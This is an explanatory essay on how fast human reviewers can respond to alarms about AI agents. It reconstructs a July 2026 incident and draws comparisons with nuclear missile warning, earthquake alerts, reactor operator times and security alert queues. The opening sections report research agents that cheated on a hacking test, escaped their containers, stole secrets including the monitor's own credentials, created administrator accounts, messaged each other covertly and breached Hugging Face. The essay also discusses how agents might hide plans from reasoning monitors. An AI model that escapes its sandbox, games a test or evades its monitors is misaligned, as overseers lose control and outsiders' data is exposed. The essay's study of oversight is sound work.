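
Hugging Face also used AI agents in the investigation to analyse the log in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A response plan that depends on AI can therefore stall if nobody has tested the models on such requests.

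Hugging Face limited the damage. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were trying to cheat on. The company removed the agents' access by revoking credentials and rebuilding the compromised machines, but the agents had already read private code.

### 19 July at OpenAI

OpenAI did not learn of its part in the attack from its own monitors. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, four days after the attack had ended, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

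On 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, in activity that OpenAI says was separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. The main events ran as follows:

- **12:03.** A security tool raises an alert about unusual requests involving accounts for Artifactory.
- **14:43.** Using stolen tokens, agents have read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself.
- **15:59.** Agents control one of the underlying machines, outside the container meant to confine them.
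- **16:48.** An agent creates a new administrator account.
- **17:34.** Agents solve a challenge in the test they were meant to be taking.
- **17:37.** Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.

The effort to stop the agents began 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert. The agents had taken the secrets in less than half that time. They took control of the machine nearly four hours after the alert, so even a fairly slow response could have prevented that step.

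The full response took longer than 5 hours 34 minutes because the stop took time to complete. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, almost 13 hours after the alert. In the first hours of that day they also shut down six groups of containers the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents were using for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI also shut down the container service used for training. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

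The alert may not have been the first usable sign, either. At 08:46 on 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials and used it to give themselves administrator access. If the records of that access were good enough to raise an alarm, the response took more than six days from then. On 19 July, after the earlier run had ended, agents in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

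OpenAI does not say how much of the 5 hours 34 minutes went to queueing, decision and stopping, so outsiders can't tell which took longest. The day and hour may have affected the response time, since 19 July was a Sunday and 12:03 UTC is just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends.

The connection with Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because someone had used them in the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

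### Testing the 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since set response targets. Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions should trigger a notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page within "a short period of time".

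If the two periods run consecutively and each takes its full 30 minutes, the alert at 12:03 leads to a notification at 12:33 and a pause at 13:03. The pause would come 100 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets, and 4 hours 34 minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

This result assumes that OpenAI's targets would have applied to the 19 July alert. OpenAI set them for monitors that read agents' reasoning, but the alert came from a security tool that watches accounts. The alert would also have had to count as severe, and at the time nothing connected it with Hugging Face.

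The staff would also have had to leave the alert uncleared. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real and still let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have to ask whether the alert was false, not whether the run needed to stop, so a real breach would lead to a pause even if it seemed tolerable. The rule would have changed the 27 June decision if the staff had followed it strictly, but someone who regards hacking as normal in a hacking test could still call the alert a false positive.

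The calculation also treats the pause as immediate and complete. Staff must first work out which runs to pause, and OpenAI linked the alert of 19 July to ExploitGym only later. The agents' administrator account was deleted more than seven hours after the stop began. A pause that began at 13:03 and took as long would have ended at about 20:20, though early on it might still have halted the agents that were reading the secrets. OpenAI says it is developing tools to halt evaluations by type across the company, and the margin of 100 minutes depends heavily on how fast those tools work.

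Finally, the agents would have had to keep to the same timetable and take nothing important before 13:03. OpenAI's table lists the tokens as coming from a machine that was already compromised by 14:43, but does not give the time the agents got into it. Pausing the agents also does not cancel credentials they have already copied elsewhere.

The next table applies the same one-hour response to other moments in the incident, again assuming the pause itself takes no time. In the first six rows, the harm is a step in the attack on Hugging Face.

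| Possible first sign | Harm to prevent | Intervention window | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, scanning alert | First disclosure, 11 July, 04:38 | more than 13 days | more than 13 days |
| 5 July, 19:50, security incident | First disclosure | 5 days 8 h 48 min | 5 days 7 h 48 min |
| 8 July, 00:06, internet access | First disclosure | 3 days 4 h 32 min | 3 days 3 h 32 min |
| 11 July, 03:12, file built | First disclosure | 1 h 26 min | 26 min |
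| 11 July, 04:35, file uploaded | First disclosure | 3 min | −57 min |
| 11 July, 04:38, first disclosure | Commands on a server, 16:07 | 11 h 29 min | 10 h 29 min |
| 19 July, 12:03, account alert | 956 secrets read, 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | 1 h 40 min |

A one-hour response is fast enough in every row except the one that starts with the upload. For the three earliest signs, even the 5 hours 34 minutes of 19 July would have been fast enough. OpenAI had days to act on those signs but did not decide to stop the agents and keep them stopped. A team that needs 30 minutes to assess an alert cannot prevent a disclosure that comes three minutes after the upload.

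### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first disclosure, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. The claim is plausible because by then agents had been on the internet for more than two days and had taken control of an outside customer's software.

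It is still a retrospective estimate. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what the agents had done, and it says hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs. A monitor tested on the case that inspired it will tend to look better than it would on an unfamiliar one. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the claim because OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of their work.

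OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. The July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor falsely paged staff about 1 per cent of them, checking the 200 false alarms at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours of staff time. A genuine page might then sit in the queue for most of the day of warning it provided, or reach someone who had already dismissed dozens like it.

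Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research runs. The research runs also lacked the safeguards of its commercial products, such as a second model that checks risky calls before they run. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that models under test lacked proper monitoring. By the employees' account, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible.

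The agents visibly broke rules while preparing the attack. They used a package service to talk to one another, went online from a sandbox and took administrator access that nobody had given them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Because the preparation gave usable signs, slow judgement and missing coverage explain the damage better than a lack of warning does. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about an agent that keeps to the rules until its last step. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning would also have less evidence if the agent left its plans out of that reasoning.

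OpenAI's agents have since broken out again. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article of 30 September, describes a new OpenAI report on agents that reached the public internet without permission, the first such case since the preventive measures OpenAI says it took. OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and its research chief, Mark Chen, said the company now monitors all training runs. A minute-by-minute timeline of that response would test the 30-minute targets better than a replay of the July intrusion, because OpenAI could not have adjusted its monitors to the new breakout in advance.

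## Decision windows in missile and earthquake warning

OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to clear a severe alert. A ballistic missile takes about as long to fly from Russia to the United States. In that time, American officers have to detect the attack and decide whether it is real. If the president wants to use the country's land-based missiles before they are destroyed, he or she also has to order the launch in that time. Several false alarms have tested how quickly people can judge such a warning. Earthquake warnings often give people only seconds, and work best with quick or automatic responses.

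### The 30 minutes after a missile launch

Only the president can order an American nuclear strike. The tightest deadline applies to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. It matters most for missiles in fixed silos because, unlike bombers, they can't move out of danger. The steps run as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the attacker's rocket motors. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, the satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, so they saw an attack within about five minutes of launch.
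2. Radars track the missiles themselves. Those of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, so they confirmed an attack about halfway through its flight.
3. Duty officers at several command centres confer by telephone. If the threat still looks real, they bring in more senior people and finally the president.
4. The president hears the assessment and the options, and decides.
5. The Pentagon transmits the order and crews launch the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, who put this at about a minute for the order and two minutes for the land-based missiles to fire. Nobody can call them back.

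Estimates of the president's share of this time vary widely. The Congressional Research Service puts it at less than ten minutes. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House security staff in the 1970s, put it at three to seven minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best.

These estimates partly measure different things. The figure of less than ten minutes includes time for the president to absorb the information, while Lewis counts only the time left to weigh the options after others have assessed the attack. Estimates of how long the launch itself takes also differ. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), an analysis by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allows 11 minutes for the launch crews and another four for decoding and transmitting orders. A 1975 RAND report estimates that the missiles would be at high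 altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair, who served in the early 1970s, says a launch took three minutes at most.

For a rough calculation, suppose radar confirms the attack at minute 15 and the president's missiles must be launched by minute 30. The table shows how these differences affect the number of minutes left for the president.

| Time to assess the attack and brief the president | Launch takes 3 minutes | Launch takes 7 minutes | Launch takes 15 minutes |
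|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 9 | 5 | none |
| 6 minutes | 6 | 2 | none |

The real timetable is secret, and newer radars may confirm an attack sooner. But plausible differences in assumptions about the other steps can account for almost the whole published range, even if the estimates agree on how fast presidents think.

Missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, was told by phone that a warning system had detected such a missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that the call made Odom wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

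The deadline applies only to launching the missiles in silos before they are hit. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so a president who waited could still retaliate. But the country would lose some or all of its silo missiles, and the attack might also damage the system for sending orders.

### How officers recognised false attacks

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos to and from the White House, officers at two other command centres noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and satellites showed no launches. A conference of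 senior officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes, without involving the president.

By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's command aircraft for nuclear war, without the president on board. Accounts of the other precautions conflict. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews were going to their planes.

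The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty minicomputer, which inserted random 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the times. On 28 May, 2,020 missiles appeared on a screen for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, the command had sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Ten minutes later, a Pentagon display also showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

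The officers had good reason to doubt the warning, because NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed no attack. The satellite and radar readings on the other centres' display boards were also blank. Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the right people had recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes.

Ending the alert took much longer. The conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display, and Strategic Air Command stood its crews down a minute after that. A real missile from Russia would have landed by then. The delay did no damage because nobody was going to launch without a positive order.

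Engineers changed the software to catch the error, but the change failed when the error recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, yet the bomber alert lasted 17 minutes.

### Why a second source of evidence helped

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes the safeguard behind these judgements. A warning counts as a viable threat only if two independent sources agree and rely on different physical principles, such as heat and radar reflections. Suppose a satellite system and a radar each produce one ten-minute false alarm a year. If the faults are independent, the false alarms will overlap about once in 26,000 years.

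This arithmetic can fail when a component that both systems share is faulty. In 1979 the display was wrong, and an officer with no other information would have seen what looked like a well-confirmed attack. The officers could check the display against the sensors, which were correct, because some sensor data reached them directly.

The good record of human judgement is limited as evidence because it comes only from false alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD's confidence in the warning had been "no" in all of them. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have had the same perfect record. The alarms show how quickly people can reject a false warning, but not whether they would recognise a real attack in time.

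The international situation may also have helped. According to the National Security Archive, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same displays could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

### What the short window prevented

Nobody could find the cause of an alarm in the few minutes available to decide how to respond. NORAD did not find the fault behind the 3 June alarm in time to prevent the next one, and Brown later reported that engineers could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. A president who intended to launch on warning also could not wait for a nuclear explosion, the best evidence of an attack. In 1970, a panel reviewing the Defense Department warned that without confirmed explosions, a president might never be sure that an attack was under way.

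There might also be no time to consult allies. When Britain asked in 1958 for an agreed procedure before any nuclear retaliation, a State Department official judged that if the only evidence was an electronic warning, there "might be time" for the two governments to discuss it.

During one false alarm, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, may have used up nearly all of President Carter's decision time before Carter knew of it. Gates recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before calling Carter, and Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The story is second-hand and its date is uncertain. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019),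 an arms-control specialist, places it in June 1980.

### Precautions that officers could reverse

Strategic Air Command deliberately started its bombers' engines before it knew whether the attack was real. As Brown explained to Carter, the command had kept some armed bombers in the air during the 1950s and 1960s. Better warning let it keep them on the ground, as long as crews got ready at every missile warning, however unlikely it looked. If the alarm was false, the crews could shut the engines down, having lost some fuel and a night's sleep.

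This kind of caution isn't possible with missiles. Analysts at the National Security Council wrote around 1960 that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile. They doubted that American policy would permit launching missiles based on a warning system alone.

Even a reversible step can be dangerous if an adversary sees it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert. A defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good.

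### Four ways to relieve the pressure

Chambers and colleagues wrote their study at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, after Congress asked how to give presidents more time. They identify four ways to relieve the pressure:

- The government can gain more time, for example by watching for preparations before any launch. Better sensors help less. Even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes", because the missile's flight limits the total.
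- It can use the time better, with a handbook for crises, clearer conference procedures and regular exercises for senior advisers.
- It can reduce the need to decide quickly. If forces and communications can survive an attack, a president loses less by waiting.
- It can remove the option of a quick launch, either by a change of policy or by altering the weapons so that a launch takes hours or days to prepare.

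They consider better procedures and training the best value for money, since many senior advisers have hardly practised making such a decision. They also expect intelligence on an adversary's preparations to help more than faster sensors. Such intelligence will sometimes be wrong, but they think the harm would be limited because it would prompt officials to plan rather than to launch.

They reject the fourth way for three main reasons. An adversary might be more willing to attack missiles if it knew they could not leave their silos in time. In a crisis, both sides might race to restore their weapons to readiness, and one might strike before the other had finished. Crews who no longer trained for a prompt launch would lose skill and be more likely to make mistakes when the weapons returned to alert.

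Some officials who knew the system well have criticized launch on warning. In a 1979 memo, Odom argued that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missile silos were under attack, and that the planned response would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service describes a simpler argument, that presidents who could not launch in haste would have to wait, and better information might arrive. Supporters of the policy reply that presidents are already free to wait.

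The disagreement is largely about deterrence. Chambers and colleagues argue that the American force is already survivable enough to leave a president little reason to launch quickly in most circumstances. They argue that the option to do so still deters attacks, because an attacker cannot count on destroying the missiles on the ground. Nobody can measure how many attacks this has prevented, and a critic could conclude that an option with so little use isn't worth any risk of an accidental war. The study also draws heavily on insiders. Its team interviewed 33 experts, including retired commanders of the nuclear forces, and acknowledges that many of the study's conclusions are subjective.

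### Earthquake warning

Earthquake warning systems detect shaking near the source and send an alert ahead of the waves, which travel through rock more slowly than electronic signals travel. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning a system could give if it measured the growing earthquake perfectly and sent alerts without delay.

Even an ideal earthquake warning system has to wait, because large earthquakes start out looking like small ones. It can predict strong shaking in a distant city only after the earthquake has grown large or its rupture has come close to the city. Users who want alerts only for strong shaking therefore get them later than users who accept alerts for weak shaking.

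Their main example is a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off northern California and runs south along the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. The table shows how much warning the city would receive before shaking of each stated strength arrives. Strength is measured as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Shaking that triggers the alert | Warning in San Francisco |
|---|---|
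| 2 per cent of g (light) | 48 seconds |
| 5 per cent of g | 33 seconds |
| 10 per cent of g | 19 seconds |
| 20 per cent of g (very strong) | 8 seconds |

The advantage of an early alert is slightly larger than the table suggests. The system could send the 2 per cent alert about 20 seconds after the rupture began, and shaking of 20 per cent would arrive at about 75 seconds. Someone who acted on the early alert would therefore have about 55 seconds to prepare for very strong shaking, compared with 8 for someone who waited for the strong-shaking alert. But at 20 seconds the earthquake would have reached only magnitude 7. Most earthquakes that reach magnitude 7 stop growing well short of magnitude 8, and San Francisco would then feel only weak shaking.

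Real systems have less time. In an example from Minson and colleagues, the system needs two seconds to measure the shaking and distribute the alert, and the user needs three seconds to act, so an eight-second warning would leave three seconds to spare. The timing calculation also leaves out errors in the predicted shaking, which is often wrong by a factor of two.

Most early alerts will be false, meaning that damaging shaking never arrives. Whether to accept them depends on how much disruption or expense the response causes. Train operators can slow their trains and resume normal speed if the earthquake stays small. In remarks published by the US Geological Survey, researcher Men-Andrin Meier also recommends putting down saws and chemicals and moving away from shelves. The system may be of little use to people for whom each false alert is expensive.

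A follow-up study, *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019), examined accuracy as well as timing. It found that users who choose alerts for shaking far below the level that causes damage get many false alerts but miss the fewest dangerous earthquakes. This gives the best overall result for users who can tolerate the false alerts. The finding supports the earlier advice, though it comes from largely the same team. The 2018 study left open whether systems that predict shaking directly, without first estimating the earthquake's size, could give timely warnings of strong shaking more often.

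The American military similarly accepts possible false alarms in regional missile warning in return for earlier alerts, according to the Nautilus Institute (2026), which analysed a partly redacted instruction from US Strategic Command.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

The case against relying on human review alone depends on harm happening faster than people can respond. Missile warning is a poor fit, because an attack from Russia takes about 30 minutes and officers assessed the 1979 alarm in less than six. A review that long would still be far too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Earthquake warning fits better, because in the San Francisco example the strong shaking would arrive well before a committee could finish a six-minute assessment of the alert.

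A missile launch is easier to recognize as dangerous than an agent's preparation. Satellites can detect a launch's heat from orbit, and very few harmless events look like hundreds of launches at once. An agent that reads a credentials file leaves a record much like those of thousands of honest agents. The first seconds of an earthquake are more like this preparation, since they don't reveal whether the earthquake will become dangerous. However, instruments can detect an earthquake's size as it grows, while an agent may be able to hide its plans.

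Training is unlikely to close the gap. Missile-warning officers watch around the clock for one kind of event, and launch crews rehearse constantly. Blair recalls practising launch on warning about a hundred times in two years. The officers' speed is probably close to the best a human team can achieve on such a judgement, and few companies could staff the oversight of ordinary agents this way.

The greatest difference is that an overseer who pauses an agent by mistake can let it continue. In missile warning, the attack and the response are both irreversible, so acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Decision-makers have good reason to demand strong evidence, and a short window is dangerous because it leaves them less time to get it. If a company wrongly pauses its agents 100 times for half an hour each, it loses 50 hours of their work. It can therefore act on evidence too weak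 to justify launching a missile, pausing first and investigating afterwards, as a train operator does.

Some pauses can do serious harm. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data unusable, and stopping one that controls machinery could injure someone. An attacker might also set off false alarms to shut down a service. A company has to know in advance which of its agents it can stop safely, much as Strategic Air Command knew that its crews could start their engines without committing to a flight.

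The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are still a useful guide to overseeing agents. Reviewers need evidence that the agent cannot alter and that does not depend on the monitor that raised the alarm. The OpenAI agents of 19 July 2026 had read credentials for the security tool monitoring them, so that tool's records alone might not have been enough. At PocketOS, the hosting company's own request log would have been a useful second source if a reviewer could have seen it before the deletion ran.

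A company also needs a rule for ending a pause. On 3 June 1980, officers recognised within three minutes that a missile alarm was false, but took half an hour to end the alert. If reviewers of AI agents were equally slow, most of the disruption from a false alarm would come after they knew it was false. They would be under pressure to raise the threshold for pausing, which would delay their warnings.

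Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one. That risk is greater with agents because a company may run thousands, and each can raise alarms. Making each pause less disruptive protects the agents' work, but not the attention of the people who review the alerts.

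## How quickly human reviewers can respond

The argument against relying on human review alone includes the premise that no amount of training or staffing can make people fast enough. Whether that is true depends on the intervention window. Reviewers can't stop a nine-second deletion if they only see it afterwards, but in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents, defenders had hours or days to respond during most stages.

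A human reviewer's response time is the time it takes to notice the danger, reach the case in the queue, understand it, decide and act. People whose main job is watching for danger can notice it quickly. The missile-warning officers of 1979 spotted anomalies within a minute, but at Hugging Face nobody put the warning signals together for most of a weekend. Estimates for a president's launch decision suggest that deciding can take a few minutes even after others have assessed the evidence. Reaching and understanding a case can take much longer, and the best evidence on this comes from nuclear control rooms and company security teams.

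### The minimum times that engineers allow

Reactor designers have to choose which safety actions to leave to operators and which to automate. In the United States, they can use the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. An earlier edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), gives minimum times that a designer must allow before relying on an operator. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports these times, which depend on the number of separate manipulations, such as closing a valve.

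| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total for one manipulation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 reactor-years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 reactor-years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

The diagnosis ends when the operator decides to follow a particular procedure, so it covers both understanding and deciding. The times come from tests in control-room simulators in the 1980s and are estimates at the 95 per cent level, so most crews were quicker.

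Operators get four times as long to diagnose the rarest events as the most common ones, and sabotage by an AI agent would be a rare event for most reviewers. If a reviewer had to kill a process, revoke a credential and block a server, the formula for the rarest events would allow 20 + 5 + 3 = 28 minutes. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 840 steps in that time.

European regulators use a simpler rule. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. The association of western European regulators has the same rule for reactors but counts the time from the fault, while ONR counts it from when the operator receives the warning. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing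 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

ONR explains that the 30-minute figure is not based on a systematic analysis of operators' response times. It reasons that people make most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed and face many alarms at once. The rule gives them time to think and requires designers to build automatic systems that can handle the problem without them. During the half-hour, operators may start a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly.

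The response time assumed for a single accident can therefore vary a good deal. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean nuclear engineering company, discuss a break in a pipe that draws coolant out of the reactor. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes, while the American regulator accepted 10 minutes for the design on which the Korean plants were modelled. The standard gives 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how often engineers expect such a break. Lee and colleagues consider 30 minutes too cautious because assuming a longer delay makes the calculated accident worse.

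Refineries and chemical plants use similar minimums for alarms. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) cites EEMUA's guide to alarm systems, which recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm that counts as a safety measure. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as typical if the operator can act from the control room.

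Akintoye and Harrow estimate the time available as

(hazardous value − alarm value) / rate of change

In one case, an alarm sounds when a compressor's outlet reaches 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 10°C a minute, the operator would have four minutes to respond. In simulations of this fault and two others on the same distillation unit, the time available was well below the minimum for an operator to respond. The alarms could still help an alert operator, but the designers could not count them as protection and needed automatic shutdowns.

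Speed also affects reliability. In *Item B-17*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an accident begins, and once in 1,000 later on. For automatic controls, they assumed one failure in 10,000. These were rough figures for ranking safety projects in 1982, and the staff warned that a more careful analysis could change the project's score by a factor of 10 or even 100. If the figures are roughly right, giving an urgent task to a person instead of a machine leads to about 100 times as many failures. The comparison works for reactors because engineers can specify in advance which readings should trigger a shutdown, but nobody can yet specify harmful tool calls nearly as precisely.

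### Understanding a case or pressing stop

ONR accepts much shorter times for some simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who is already at the controls and can make the load safe by stopping. The driver faces few possible faults, all easy to recognise, and the right response is always the same. ONR also looks for a clear signal, no competing tasks and immediate feedback that the action has worked.

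A user watching a coding agent from the keyboard can be in much the same position. If the agent announces that it is about to delete a folder the user wants to keep, the user can press stop within seconds without working out why. But this works only if the user is looking at the screen and can recognise the dangerous step before it takes effect. In the PocketOS deletion, the server may have accepted the request a fraction of a second after the agent sent it.

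A reviewer who receives alerts from thousands of agents joins each case in the middle of an unfamiliar task. It takes minutes to find out what the agent was asked to do, what the flagged command would change and whether stopping it is safe. Software can stop every agent that triggers an alert faster than a person can, so a reviewer who does this without judging the alerts only adds delay. Remote reviewers are useful for understanding the case, which is slow but can wait until software has paused the agent.

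### How long security analysts spend on an alert

Companies already have people who respond to automated alerts all day in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's computers for signs of attack. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a study in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, who investigated 37 per cent. Even if all seven worked every day, each would have to investigate about 229 alerts a day, or about one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

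The study's sponsor, Crogl, sells an AI product for handling alerts. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security site, reports similar findings from another vendor, Vectra AI, which surveyed 1,450 security specialists in February 2026. Respondents reported an average of almost 3,000 alerts a day, of which 63 per cent received no attention. Antipov points out that these figures are respondents' estimates, not counts from system records.

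An average response time calculated from investigated alerts leaves out the worst cases, which are the alerts nobody opens. Teams presumably skip the alerts that look least serious. A careful agent's preparation would also look unimportant, so the skipped alerts may include the ones that would have given the most warning.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides a better measurement of the time analysts need. Bono, who works at Microsoft, had 167 security analysts sort emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts without AI help took about 2.3 minutes per email. (Bono's table labels the times as seconds, but they match the totals shown only if the unit is minutes.) Each email came with screenshots and other evidence, and the analysts only had to choose between "malicious" and "not malicious", so working out what an agent has done over several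 hours would usually take longer.

### Why waiting can take longer than reviewing

Suppose a reviewer can clear 6 alerts an hour, or one every 10 minutes on average. If alerts arrive at random, the waiting time depends strongly on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest model of a queue, with arrivals at an average rate λ and reviews at an average rate μ, the mean time from an alert's arrival to its clearance is

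T = 1 / (μ − λ)

At 3 alerts an hour, T is 1/(6 − 3) hours, or 20 minutes. At 5 an hour, T is 60 minutes, even though the reviewer works just as fast and is still free a sixth of the time. The reviewer can't use that free time to review alerts that haven't arrived yet, so when several arrive close together, the later ones wait.

The model also gives the share of alerts that take longer than a time t, which is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

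| Alerts per hour | Mean time to clearance | Share taking over 30 minutes | Share taking over 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 22% | 5% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 61% | 37% |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 78% | 61% |

If 6 or more alerts arrive per hour, the queue and the waits keep growing. Even with no queue, about 5 per cent of alerts take more than 30 minutes, because some cases are much harder than average. A company that wants nearly every alert cleared within half an hour therefore needs reviewers who spend most of their time waiting for alerts.

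The model's assumption that alerts arrive independently is optimistic, because a faulty update can make hundreds of agents behave oddly at once. If 50 alerts arrive together, one reviewer needs more than eight hours to clear them.

When harmful runs are rare, most of the alerts that reviewers handle are false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and its monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then face about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 42 an hour. If each reviewer can handle 6 an hour, seven on duty at all times could barely keep up. That would take about 29 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. To keep waits short by having reviewers busy only half the time, the company would need 14 on duty and about 59 full-time staff.

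If one session a day is dangerous and the monitor always catches it, about one alert in 1,000 is genuine. A reviewer who clears 48 alerts per shift would see a genuine one about once every 21 shifts, and would find it hard to keep taking each alert seriously.

The 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate in this example applies to whole sessions. If it applied to each tool call and a session contained 100 calls, the million sessions would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. Real monitors may do worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check for the company's coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, about a third of harmless 100-call sessions would contain at least one false alarm. Anthropic sends these blocks back to the agent, which usually tries another approach, so people see few of them.

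### When an AI tells the analyst that an email is safe

Security teams increasingly use AI to sort alerts before an analyst reads them. Antipov's article opens with the claim that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had labelled them "safe". The claim very probably comes from Bono's trial, in which analysts missed 46 per cent of the malicious emails that the AI had labelled safe. Analysts without the AI missed 17 per cent, a ratio of 2.7.

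Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups. One worked without AI, another saw the AI's verdict and reasons for each email, and the third got its emails in the order the AI suggested without knowing an AI was involved. Each analyst had 25 emails, five of them malicious. The AI had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by swapping in false verdicts with plausible explanations. Everyone in the group that saw the verdicts learned beforehand that "safe" verdicts were right about 95 per cent of the time.

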